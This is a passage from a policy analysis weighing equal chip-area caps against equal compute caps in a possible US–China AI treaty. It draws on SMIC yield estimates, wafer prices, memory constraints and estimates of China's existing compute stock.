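Under a compute cap, a country whose engineers double the speed of a chip may own only half as many of those chips. An area cap lets the country keep the extra compute. Much of the 3.2-fold gain in compute per area between Nvidia's A100 and H100 came from Nvidia's designers, and a supporter of area caps would argue that a treaty about hardware should not allow the United States fewer chips because of their skill. An area cap would also let China keep the gains made by Huawei's designers, who got more compute out of 7-nanometre silicon than Nvidia had.

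Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe the rivalry over AI as a competition for inputs such as compute, fabs, talent and energy. They conclude that no ceiling can work, since inspectors cannot check GPU-hours, model weights or engineering talent. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the essay, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. A supporter of area caps can accept their premise and reply that inspectors can count silicon, but must then concede that capping one input would leave the others free.

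The phrase "what a state puts in" is a weak point in the argument. US pressure has kept extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, so some of the gap between the two sides' chips comes from American policy and has little to do with ingenuity. The argument also depends on a square millimetre taking the two states about the same effort to produce, which is an empirical question.

### Who sets the conversion rates

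A cap on computing power needs a table of how much each chip counts toward it. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses an American chip, the H100, as its unit. Other American analysts also count in American chips. For example, CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, estimated that a US rule of January 2026 would let China buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 of Nvidia's H200s.

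The laggard's worry is what the unit measures, since a unit can carry a company's name and still be neutral. Scher and colleagues define their unit in two ways, by the H100's 16-bit speed and by its TPP. The two definitions give the same count for the H100 but not for Nvidia's B300, which counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP, based on its 4-bit speed, and as fewer by 16-bit speed. If the leader, the United States, chose the 16-bit definition, it could own more B300s under the same ceiling.

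The table can also err in China's favor, so each government could find jobs on which the table puts it at a disadvantage. One B300 has the same TPP as 6.75 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, but those 6.75 chips would move 27 terabytes a second to and from their memory, against 8 for the B300. On work limited by memory speed, an equal TPP cap would give China more than three times the American capacity, if Huawei could get enough memory to build the chips.

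Negotiators could not easily avoid the dispute by counting the work that chips actually do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside, even with sensors, because chips run at anything from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their peak. A treaty would therefore have to use peak ratings, which overstate the output of Huawei's older chips relative to the H100. The 910C has 81 per cent of the H100's TPP but did only 60 per cent of its work in DeepSeek's reported test, so it would use up about a third more of China's allowance than its real output justifies.

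That overcharge is a fair complaint about TPP. It is a poor reason to prefer area, as the arithmetic shows for a ceiling equal to a million H100s, if China filled its allowance with 910Cs:

| | Equal TPP cap | Equal area cap |
|---|---|---|
| 910Cs allowed | 1.24 million | 612,000 |
| Rated computing power, in H100s | 1,000,000 | 495,000 |
| Work done at 60 per cent per chip, in H100s | 742,000 | 367,000 |

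Under the TPP cap, the bad conversion rate leaves China about a quarter short of the parity that the treaty is meant to provide. An equal-area cap leaves it nearly two thirds short. A different test result would not change which cap leaves China further behind, because it would change how much work each chip does, not how many chips are allowed. For the two caps to allow the same number, the TPP table would have to count each 910C as 1.6 H100s, twice its advertised rating. The ratio is almost the same for the newer Ascend 950, with 1.98 million chips allowed under the TPP cap and 1.02 million under the area cap.

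China would have to distrust the table a great deal before area became the safer choice. It could fix a smaller error more easily by bargaining over the table, for example by asking for the 910C's rating to be cut by about a quarter.

### Keeping the gains from catching up

Suppose SMIC and Huawei improved from the Ascend 950's 10.0 TPP per square millimetre to the H100's 19.4. Under an area cap, China could replace its old chips and nearly double its computing power without anyone's permission. Under a compute cap that it had already reached, China would need about half as much silicon and would probably save electricity, but its computing power would stay the same.

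Dodge and Hochberg supply a premise for this argument in a part of the essay that they did not attribute to Claude. They say China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind, and that it gains by "slowing everyone else down" while it speeds up. They offer this as a warning to Washington, but it would also give Beijing a reason to choose a unit that leaves room to speed up.

An equal area cap also lets the leader gain computing power by improving its chips. Replacing B300s with Rubin chips would raise the United States' computing power per square millimetre about 2.5 times, and the treaty would permit the full increase. A lagging state that caught up in chipmaking would reach parity in computing power, which equal compute caps would have allowed from the first day. It would do better under an area cap only if it overtook the leader.

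### Equal numbers as equal status

A treaty that sets the same cap for both states is easy to explain and hard to read as ranking one above the other. Chinese analysts describe the two countries as peers in AI. The English edition of the Tsinghua report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), calls them "two major AI powers" in its opening lines. A Chinese government that described the countries this way would find it hard to sign a treaty that allowed the United States three times as much of anything.

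Simplicity also helps when negotiators have little data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, partly because the data for such negotiations does not exist. For an area cap, fabs at least know how many wafers they process and how large their dies are.

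But an equal TPP cap would also give both states the same number. The status argument therefore rules out unequal ceilings in any unit, but it is not a reason to choose square millimetres over TPP. Area does have one diplomatic advantage. Beijing could tell its public that the treaty recognises China as an equal, and Washington could tell Congress that the treaty preserves the American lead. Both statements would be true, though the second could embarrass the Chinese leaders who made the first.

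### Why a laggard might accept less computing power

An equal-compute cap would give the lagging state about twice as many chips as an equal-area cap, so a lagging state offered both should choose equal compute. The leading state would probably never offer it.

Gan's model shows what the leader would give up. The follower starts six months behind a leader that has paused development. It needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. A leader that discovered secret work by the follower would have that much less time to respond, and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter such work. These figures follow from assumed inputs, including the six-month lag, and are not estimates for the United States and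 China. It is easier to trust the model's more general result that the leader gets less warning when the follower has more compute.

The United States might therefore reject equal compute altogether, or demand far more intrusive inspections in return. China would then choose between equal area, a compute cap with a larger American ceiling, and no treaty. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If both states filled equal area allowances, the ratio would be 3.2 to 1 with B300s against Ascend 950s, and about 8 to 1 with Rubin. Either would be better for China than no treaty, provided it could make enough chips to fill its allowance.

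Sources disagree about how much the remaining deficit would hurt. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state with more compute could spend it on AI systems that speed up research into better algorithms, which would widen its lead. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by contrast, catalogued past innovations in algorithms, estimated how many would have fitted under various caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The caps that might slow it were one-tenth to one-hundredth of the compute that developers used to train leading models in 2025. Because that result is based on past innovations, it may not hold once AI systems do much of the research.

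A laggard that expects to catch up has the best reason to choose an equal-area cap, but it is betting on its progress relative to the leader's. Suppose Washington offered a compute cap fixed at 3.2 to 1 in its favor, the same ratio an equal-area cap would give if the United States used B300s and China used Ascend 950s. If China then doubled its compute per area while the United States stood still, the ratio under the area cap would fall to 1.6 to 1. If instead the United States moved to Rubin while China stood still, the ratio would widen to about 8 to 1, and China would have done better with the fixed cap. A state that expects to catch up can therefore object to unequal ceilings both because they would lock in its disadvantage and because they deny it equal status. A laggard that expected to fall further behind would do better to accept them.

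A laggard that fears inspection has less to gain from an area cap. Counting area would keep inspectors away from its chip designs, which matters most for military processors that no foreign laboratory can buy and take apart. But inspectors would still visit its data centres, and a flow cap would bring them into its fabs, where they could work out the yield from the number of wafers going in and working dies coming out. SMIC does not publish its yield, and knowing it would help Washington judge how well its export controls are working. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, points out that parties to such a deal must trust each other not to use inspections to gather intelligence. A state with that worry would want a stock cap, with inspectors in the data centres only, and would care more about where inspectors could go than about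 whether they counted in square millimetres or TPP.

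## Whether equal area costs both states equal effort

The argument that an area cap limits what a state puts in depends on a square millimetre of working processor taking both sides about the same effort. Effort could mean the money spent on a wafer, the wafers a fab starts, machine hours, the engineers who develop and run the process, or the electricity the finished chips draw. Electricity comes closest to supporting the argument. A million H100s contain 814 million square millimetres of silicon and draw 700 megawatts, while the same area in Huawei's Atlas 350 cards would draw about 610 megawatts. Manufacturing effort is less equal, and the size of the gap depends mostly on SMIC's yield, which the company keeps secret.

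### Why N+3's finest layer takes more steps

The wires in a chip's lowest layers run in parallel, and the distance from one to the next is called the pitch. SMIC's lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nanometres in one exposure. To get finer lines, a fab prints a coarse set, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin lines in place of each one, at half the printed pitch.

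Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in the lowest wiring layer of SMIC's N+3. To reach that pitch with one halving, SMIC would have to print lines 65 nanometres apart, which is too close for a single exposure. It therefore appears to print lines 130 nanometres apart and halve the pitch twice, a method called quadruple patterning. The same layer on TSMC's N6 has a pitch of about 40 nanometres, which needs only one halving.

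Each halving adds rounds of coating and etching. The fab also needs extra masks, the stencils that carry each pattern, to cut the parallel lines into separate wires. Every mask has to line up with the pattern beneath it to within a few nanometres, because a misplaced cut can break a wire or leave two joined. The extra steps take money and machine time and give each die more chances to fail.

The extra burden is modest compared with N6. Only one wiring layer on N+3 needs the second halving, and the two layers above it need one. But Nvidia's current chips come from TSMC's N5 and N3 families, where extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers directly. According to a Korean press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, a fab making 5-nanometre chips exposes such a layer once or twice with EUV and at least four times with deep ultraviolet (DUV). That would be two to four times as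 many exposures for those layers. Exposure counts are only a rough guide to machine time because EUV scanners are slower. EUV scanners are also far more expensive, and most layers in a chip are coarse enough for either fab to print the same way.

Catching up would add to this burden for SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner sketch an N+4 process about as dense as TSMC's N5, and estimate that it would need quadruple patterning on a second wiring layer and possibly a third. They expect the step to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3 did.

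### What the two fabs charge for a wafer

Neither company publishes the cost of a wafer, so outsiders work from prices. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charged about $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer in 2024 and 2025, with a likely range of $16,000 to $19,000. It estimates $18,500 for 4 nanometres and $20,000 for 3 nanometres. TrendForce cites supply-chain sources who put a 3-nanometre wafer at $25,000 to $27,000. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports further increases in 2026, probably of 5 to 10 per cent.

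The evidence on SMIC is thinner and older. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 5- and 7-nanometre products. A year later TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) gave a similar figure and attributed the gap to SMIC's lack of EUV machines, but this may be the same claim repeated. Engineers quoted by Asia Times thought that making 5-nanometre chips with DUV could cost several times as much as with EUV. At a 50 per cent premium over TSMC's $17,500, a SMIC wafer would cost $26,250.

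SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, seemed to say the opposite in August 2026, but his remark is weak evidence about N+3 because he was talking about the whole company, which mostly makes chips on older nodes. He told analysts there was "still a big gap" between the industry's leading wafer prices and SMIC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC's average price in 2025 was only $907 a wafer, The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last year, sees above-average sales growth for 2026* reports.

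Prices are also an imperfect measure of effort. SMIC's gross margin was 25.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and TSMC's is far higher, so the gap in production costs is probably wider than the gap in prices. On the other hand, SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips, so it can charge customers who have nowhere else to go more than its costs would justify.

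### How many dies survive

Yield probably matters more than the price of the wafer. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a single defect ruins a die. If a process leaves D defects per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres catches A × D of them on average, and the probability that it catches none is:

Y = e^(−A·D)

Because area is in the exponent, a rate of defects that a phone chip can tolerate ruins most large AI processors. Results for four die sizes are:

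| Defects per cm² | Kirin 9020 phone chip, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 die, about 400 mm² | Ascend 910B die, 665 mm² | H100 die, 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 30% | 14% | 9% |

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of SMIC's Kirin phone chips worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies made with the same process would work. That corresponds to about 0.26 defects per square centimetre.

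Published estimates of SMIC's actual yield differ widely. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* collected two in mid-2025, from Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen and the consultant Sam Wang. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports Morgan Stanley's figures.

| Estimate | Date | 7-nanometre class | 5-nanometre class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers quoted by Asia Times | early 2024 | 50% | 30–40% |
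| Sankar, TD Cowen | mid-2025 | 60–70% | below 20%, on a pilot line |
| Wang | mid-2025 | 46% down to 25%, by die size | 36% down to 15%, by die size |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 30% for the 910B, forecast to reach 70% by 2027 | none given |

Much of the disagreement over yields comes from die size. Sankar was discussing the supply of Huawei's phones, and his 60 to 70 per cent yield is about what the model gives for a phone chip at 0.3 defects per square centimetre. Morgan Stanley's 30 per cent refers to a 665-square-millimetre die and implies fewer defects, about 0.18 per square centimetre. Its forecast of 70 per cent by 2027 would need about 0.05, half the rate in the best row of the table of die sizes. An early SemiAnalysis article described SMIC's N+2 as a true 7-nanometre process with good yields, but the firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September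 2025) described yields on SMIC's 7-nanometre processes as poor, partly because Ascend dies are so large.

The model probably exaggerates the losses on large dies. Between the phone processor and the largest AI chip, Wang's yields fall by 46 per cent for the 7-nanometre class and 58 per cent for the 5-nanometre class. In the model, at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, increasing the die from 137 to 665 square millimetres cuts the yield by nearly 80 per cent. Real defects cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. Designers also save damaged dies by switching off the faulty part. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks active.

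TSMC does better, though the comparison is loose. The Korean report on SemiWiki puts TSMC's 5-nanometre yield at over 90 per cent but doesn't state the die size. For large AI dies, Epoch AI estimates that the two in a B200, each about 800 square millimetres, cost $900 together. About 65 such dies fit on a wafer, so a wafer price of $17,500 implies that roughly 60 per cent of them are usable.

Yield helps explain Huawei's move from the 910C's two dies of 665 square millimetres to the Ascend 950's two of about 400. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die raises the yield from 14 to 30 per cent, and it also wastes less of the wafer's round edge. According to Morgan Stanley, 78 of the larger dies fit on a wafer, of which 11 would work. About 143 of the smaller dies would fit, of which 43 would work. The wafer would produce about 17,200 square millimetres of usable silicon instead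 of 7,100.

In March 2026, TechInsights concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre processors, because dies so much larger than a phone chip would have low yields. Two months later, TechInsights judged in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei had already done this with the Ascend 950. Huawei's packaging quality now matters more, since a failed package wastes every good die inside it.

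### Wafers started or working dies

The wafer price and the yield together determine the cost of a working square millimetre. TSMC's is about $0.56, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $900 for the B200's 1,600 square millimetres of logic. The SMIC figures below assume $26,250 a wafer and vary the two things outsiders know least about, the defect rate and how small Huawei can keep its dies.

| SMIC die size and defects per cm² | Working silicon per wafer (mm²) | Cost per working mm² | Multiple of TSMC's cost |
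|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm², 0.3 | 7,100 | $3.72 | 6.6 |
| 400 mm², 0.3 | 17,200 | $1.52 | 2.7 |
| 665 mm², 0.1 | 26,700 | $0.98 | 1.7 |
| 400 mm², 0.1 | 38,300 | $0.68 | 1.2 |

The 400-square-millimetre die at 0.3 defects is the most plausible of the four cases for the Ascend 950 today, because it uses Huawei's current design and a defect rate close to the one in Epoch AI's example, although Sankar's estimate for the 5-nanometre-class pilot line was worse. In that case, SMIC's working silicon costs nearly three times as much as TSMC's. If SMIC's defect rate fell to 0.1, the gap would almost close.

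A stock cap covers only working dies, because defective ones never reach a data centre. To fill an allowance of 814 million square millimetres, TSMC would need to process about 26,000 wafers for the United States. To fill the same allowance for China, SMIC would need about 47,000, or 1.8 times as many, at 0.3 defects per square centimetre. Each SMIC wafer would also take more steps than one of TSMC's.

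A flow cap could count wafers started instead. Both states would then start the same number of wafers at their suppliers' fabs, which is closer to equal effort, and SMIC's defective chips would reduce China's output. China would have about 55 per cent as much working silicon as the United States. The American advantage in computing power, comparing B300s with Ascend 950s, would grow from 3.2 times under a cap on working area to about 5.8 times. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre it would shrink to 2.6 times, because Huawei's small dies would waste less of a wafer than Nvidia's large ones.

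Beijing might still see an advantage in a cap on wafers, since inspectors who counted only the wafers going in would not learn SMIC's yield. It would give up computing power in exchange for that secrecy. It would also be relying on its engineers to improve yield, because each improvement would produce extra chips, whereas under a cap on working dies it would save only money and machine time.

### Memory, packaging and design

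All of this concerns the logic die, which accounts for a small part of the cost of an AI processor. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the two logic dies in a B200 cost $900, or 14 per cent of the total. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, costs $2,900. Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory, costs $1,100, and packages that fail add about $1,000. Epoch AI puts logic at 13 per cent of component costs across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in late 2025, and memory at 63 per cent. Logic stays below a fifth even at the extremes of its assumptions.

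For the leader, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were scarcer than logic. Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. They could have bought more logic area far more easily than more packaging or HBM, so a cap on area would limit the input that took the least effort to obtain.

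Leaving out memory looks even odder because memory chips are silicon too. Ahmad and Wagner put the density of recent memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, at about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, the 144 gigabytes on an Ascend 950DT would take about 3,800 square millimetres, nearly five times the area of its compute dies. The true area is probably larger, since HBM dies lose space to the vertical wires that connect them. A treaty that counted only processor dies would cover about a sixth of the silicon in the package.

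Memory is the harder part for China. CXMT began 2026 making very little HBM, and Huawei had relied on stocks bought abroad. Patel and colleagues point out that Beijing used its trade talks with Washington to ask for looser controls on HBM, not for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Packaging is the exception, because Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI counts packaging as a relative strength of China's, so the work that an area cap doesn't count is not always harder for the state that is behind.

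Engineering effort hardly depends on area. Designing a chip and writing its software costs Huawei the same whether SMIC makes a thousand or a million of them. Washington bars Huawei from the leading American programs for laying out chips, which American firms can buy, so Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have written their own. SMIC spent $774 million on research and development in 2025 across all its processes. TSMC spreads the cost of a new node among Apple, Nvidia and many other customers, while SMIC has few buyers for N+3. A low cap on Ascend production would further raise China's engineering cost per square millimetre, unless phone chips made on the same process covered more of it.

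### Area bought from Taiwan

The United States buys its chip area from TSMC, which makes the processors in the American fleet mainly in Taiwan. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, where its capacity has been sold out through 2027 since early 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, and it is expanding there. American industrial effort goes into designing chips and making some of the machines that fabs use, at companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, but a count of square millimetres doesn't include that work. China also bought part of its existing area from TSMC, which made nearly three million Ascend dies before Washington found out.

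If effort is measured by what buyers pay, equal area costs both states nearly the same. Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000, or about $24 per square millimetre, and assumes $20,000 for a Huawei Ascend 950DT, or $25 per square millimetre. At those prices, a full allowance of 814 million square millimetres would cost either state about $20 billion. This comparison gives the cap some support, but it relies on a guess at Huawei's price. Much of what Americans pay for a B300 is also Nvidia's profit, which stays in the United States and doesn't reflect industrial effort.

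### Who carries the extra cost

China would have to spend more than the United States to fill an equal area allowance, but it could afford to. At a defect density of 0.3, the wafers for a full Chinese allowance would cost about $1.2 billion, against $460 million for the American one. The difference of some $800 million is about 4 per cent of the $20 billion the finished chips would sell for. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

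SMIC can replace money more easily than machines, because export controls stop it from buying the best ones. Each Ascend wafer uses machine time that could go to phone processors, which Patel and colleagues consider the better business because small dies have much higher yields. The policy journal American Affairs reports that SMIC has faced pressure to push its DUV machines beyond their intended use for Huawei's most advanced designs, with low and inconsistent yields. The burden therefore falls first on SMIC and its other customers, and on the Chinese state insofar as it subsidises them.

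Equal area therefore does not mean equal effort. With current chips, China would use more wafers and more machine time than the United States to fill the same allowance, which puts the state that the unit is supposed to treat fairly at a disadvantage. Beijing could still prefer the unit because it is simple or leaves room to improve, but it could not argue that both states were putting in equal effort.

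## Which state each ceiling would actually limit

Whether a cap favors one state depends on what it is compared with. Critics compare equal area with equal computing power. A Chinese negotiator would also compare it with having no agreement, in which case the American fleet would keep growing. The argument from effort compares it with a cap that burdens both states equally. The same ceiling can favor the United States on one of these comparisons and China on another.

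### A model of two fleets

A ceiling limits only a state that could otherwise exceed it. For each state:

computing power = compute per area × the smaller of (ceiling, obtainable area)

A state's obtainable area is the area of silicon it could make or buy if no treaty stopped it. In an invented example, the leader gets 25 units of compute from each unit of area and can obtain 400 units of area. The laggard gets 10 units of compute from each unit of area and can obtain 60 units of area.

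| Ceiling for each state | Leader's compute | Laggard's compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 600 | 16.7 to 1 |
| 100 units of area | 2,500 | 600 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 100 units of area, if the laggard can fill it | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 units of compute | 1,000 | 600 | 1.7 to 1 |

The equal-area cap cuts the leader's computing power by three quarters and leaves the laggard's unchanged, so it strongly favors the laggard compared with no agreement. It still favors the leader compared with the equal-compute cap, because the leader keeps 2,500 units instead of 1,000.

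A cap that equalised effort would leave the laggard slightly worse off than an equal-area cap would. At the earlier estimate of 1.8 SMIC wafers for each TSMC wafer, the number of wafers that yields 100 units of area for the leader would yield about 55 for the laggard, and the ratio would be 4.5 to 1 in the leader's favour.

The level of the ceiling matters as much as the unit it is measured in. An area cap above 400 units limits neither state. Between 400 and 60, it shrinks only the leader's fleet, and the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's falls steadily from 16.7 to 2.5. Below 60, both fleets shrink in proportion and the ratio stays at 2.5, so the laggard gives up chips without improving the ratio. The laggard therefore does best with an equal-area ceiling of 60 units, the area it could obtain anyway. An equal-compute cap keeps narrowing the gap until both states have 600 units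 of compute.

### Area ceilings with weights

A treaty could keep counting area but correct for performance by weighting each unit of area. In the example, the leader's silicon would have a weight of 2.5 and the laggard's a weight of 1. Under a ceiling of 100 weighted units, the leader could hold 40 units of area, which provide 1,000 units of compute. The laggard would hold its 60, which provide 600. On the day of signing, this ceiling would have the same effect as the equal-compute cap.

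The difference appears when one state builds a better chip. In the next table, one state's compute per unit area doubles and everything else stays the same, including the area each state can obtain.

| Ceiling for each state | Ratio at signing | If the leader doubles | If the laggard doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 to 1 | 33.3 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 100 units of area | 4.2 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
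| 100 weighted units, weights frozen at signing | 1.7 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 100 weighted units, weights updated yearly | 1.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 units of compute | 1.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Frozen weights favor whichever state improves its chips after signing, and in the last column the trailing state overtakes the leader. They would also give a company with a much better chip nearly ready a reason to hold it back until negotiators had fixed the weights.

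Updating chip weights every year would remove most of the reward for raising compute per area. A leader that doubled its compute per area would have 2,000 units until the next revision and would then have to retire half its dies, though it would still save electricity. A treaty that updated every chip model's weight each year would be a compute cap with a delay of up to a year, and it would need the same table of chip ratings that defenders of area caps want to avoid.

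Drafters would also have to choose between weighting chips and weighting states. One weight per state is simpler, but it would let China fill its allowance with imported Nvidia chips at the weight meant for Ascends. An H100 would then do about twice the work counted against China's allowance, and a B300 about three times. Weights based on transistor density alone would avoid the need for chip ratings, but would leave the leader with the unexplained advantage of 1.3 to 4 times found in the earlier chip comparisons.

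### What each state adds in a year

The real counterparts of "400" and "60" are uncertain, partly because it is unclear how many wafers SMIC can process. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that its capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called their estimates conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China was producing under 20,000 a month and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

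The lower figure looks safer for early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites an estimate by the bank UBS of only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese production at 28 nanometres and below, which leaves room for far fewer at 7. Zhao Haijun of SMIC also told analysts that some tools SMIC had bought might not be assembled into production lines that year, because it could not yet get the equipment that goes with them. Neither figure is a good guide to the fabs that Huawei is building for itself, which Patel and colleagues expect to add to the total.

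Even 20,000 wafers a month is more than Huawei's newest chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, in this mix:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, with slower memory that Chinese firms can supply
- 430,000 of the 910C, with foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles and smuggling
- 320,000 of the 950DT, three quarters of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory

The two 950 models together total 1.07 million packages, which contain 2.14 million dies. They require about 50,000 wafers a year at 43 working dies per wafer, the yield used earlier for dies of this size. That is a fifth of the low estimate of capacity.

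*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Other designers and phone makers want the same wafers, and Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues, who compare wafers with high-bandwidth memory rather than with design ability, find memory scarcer.

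Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. At the die sizes used earlier, that is about 10 billion square millimetres of silicon, against 1.43 billion for Huawei. Nvidia's lead is 7 to 1 in area and 26 to 1 in computing power (23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000).

Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes how many wafers this output takes. If 39 large dies work on each wafer, as Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 implied, Nvidia needs about 300,000 wafers a year, or 25,000 a month. That is slightly more than Nikkei's figure for China and less than half of SemiAnalysis's. With enough memory, and with every advanced wafer used for AI, SMIC could produce roughly 4 billion square millimetres of working Ascend dies a year on the low estimate and 12 billion on the high one. So China can obtain only a small area mainly because it lacks memory and uses its wafers for other things,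 and a treaty could not treat that area as fixed.

Other forecasts put Huawei lower. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) expected Chinese fabs to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half Epoch AI's figure. It averaged two forecasts, one of which assumed that Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory, while Epoch AI counts the 950PR, which doesn't need that memory. McGuire estimates that Huawei would have 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 if it made two million chips, a number he considers very aggressive. Epoch AI's central estimate is just under 4 per cent, and its upper limit is 6 per cent.

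A flow cap would work on these quantities as follows, if 85 per cent of Nvidia's output went to American users, the share that CNAS assumes for the H200:

| Yearly ceiling for each state | United States adds (H100-equivalents) | China adds (H100-equivalents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 million | 880,000 | 22 to 1 |
| 3 billion mm² | 6.9 million | 880,000 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 1.43 billion mm² | 3.3 million | 880,000 | 3.7 to 1 |

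Any yearly ceiling between about 1.4 and 8.5 billion square millimetres would limit only the United States. The top row leaves out the processors that Google, Amazon and AMD design, so the uncapped American total is higher than shown.

### What China already holds

The model so far gives China a fleet made at SMIC, which is wrong for most of the chips it uses today. In 2024, about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, at a time when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B. (Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped that year, which would still be about half the Nvidia number.)

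*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up China's chips by origin to get 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The areas in this table are calculated from the die sizes given earlier, with chips smuggled in 2024 counted as H100s and chips smuggled in 2025 or rented abroad counted as B200s, which ChinaTalk rates at 2.5 H100s each.

| Origin | H100-equivalents | Die area (million mm²) |
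|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally | 441,000 | 1,580 |
| Smuggled chips, mostly Nvidia | 452,000 | about 330 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 701,000 | 1,260 |
| Other Chinese designers | 203,000 | about 330, if they match the 910C |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | about 700 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rented chips, at 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the smuggled ones, at 190,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

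A companion article worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also arrived at 2.8 million. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the figure depends on an assumed usage rate. The method puts China's minimum need at 558,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet is busy 20 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, the estimate would be 1.4 million.

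Even in the Huawei row, few if any chips can be attributed to SMIC with certainty. The 910Bs and 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts contain 1.9 million dies. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needed about 2.4 million. SMIC also made Ascend dies, but the 2.9 million from TSMC could have supplied all of these chips.

The largest block of China's silicon supplies the least computing power for its area. Nearly 1.5 million of the legally bought chips are H20s, a version of the H200 that Nvidia degraded to stay under the US performance limits of the time. An H20 has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H200 but about 15 per cent of its computing power, or 2.9 TPP per square millimetre against 10.0 for an Ascend 950. China's H20s would use up 1.2 billion square millimetres of its allowance and supply 224,000 H100-equivalents. A stock cap low enough to limit China would give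 it a reason to scrap the H20s first, although their fast memory makes them good at serving models to users.

### Where a stock ceiling would start to bind

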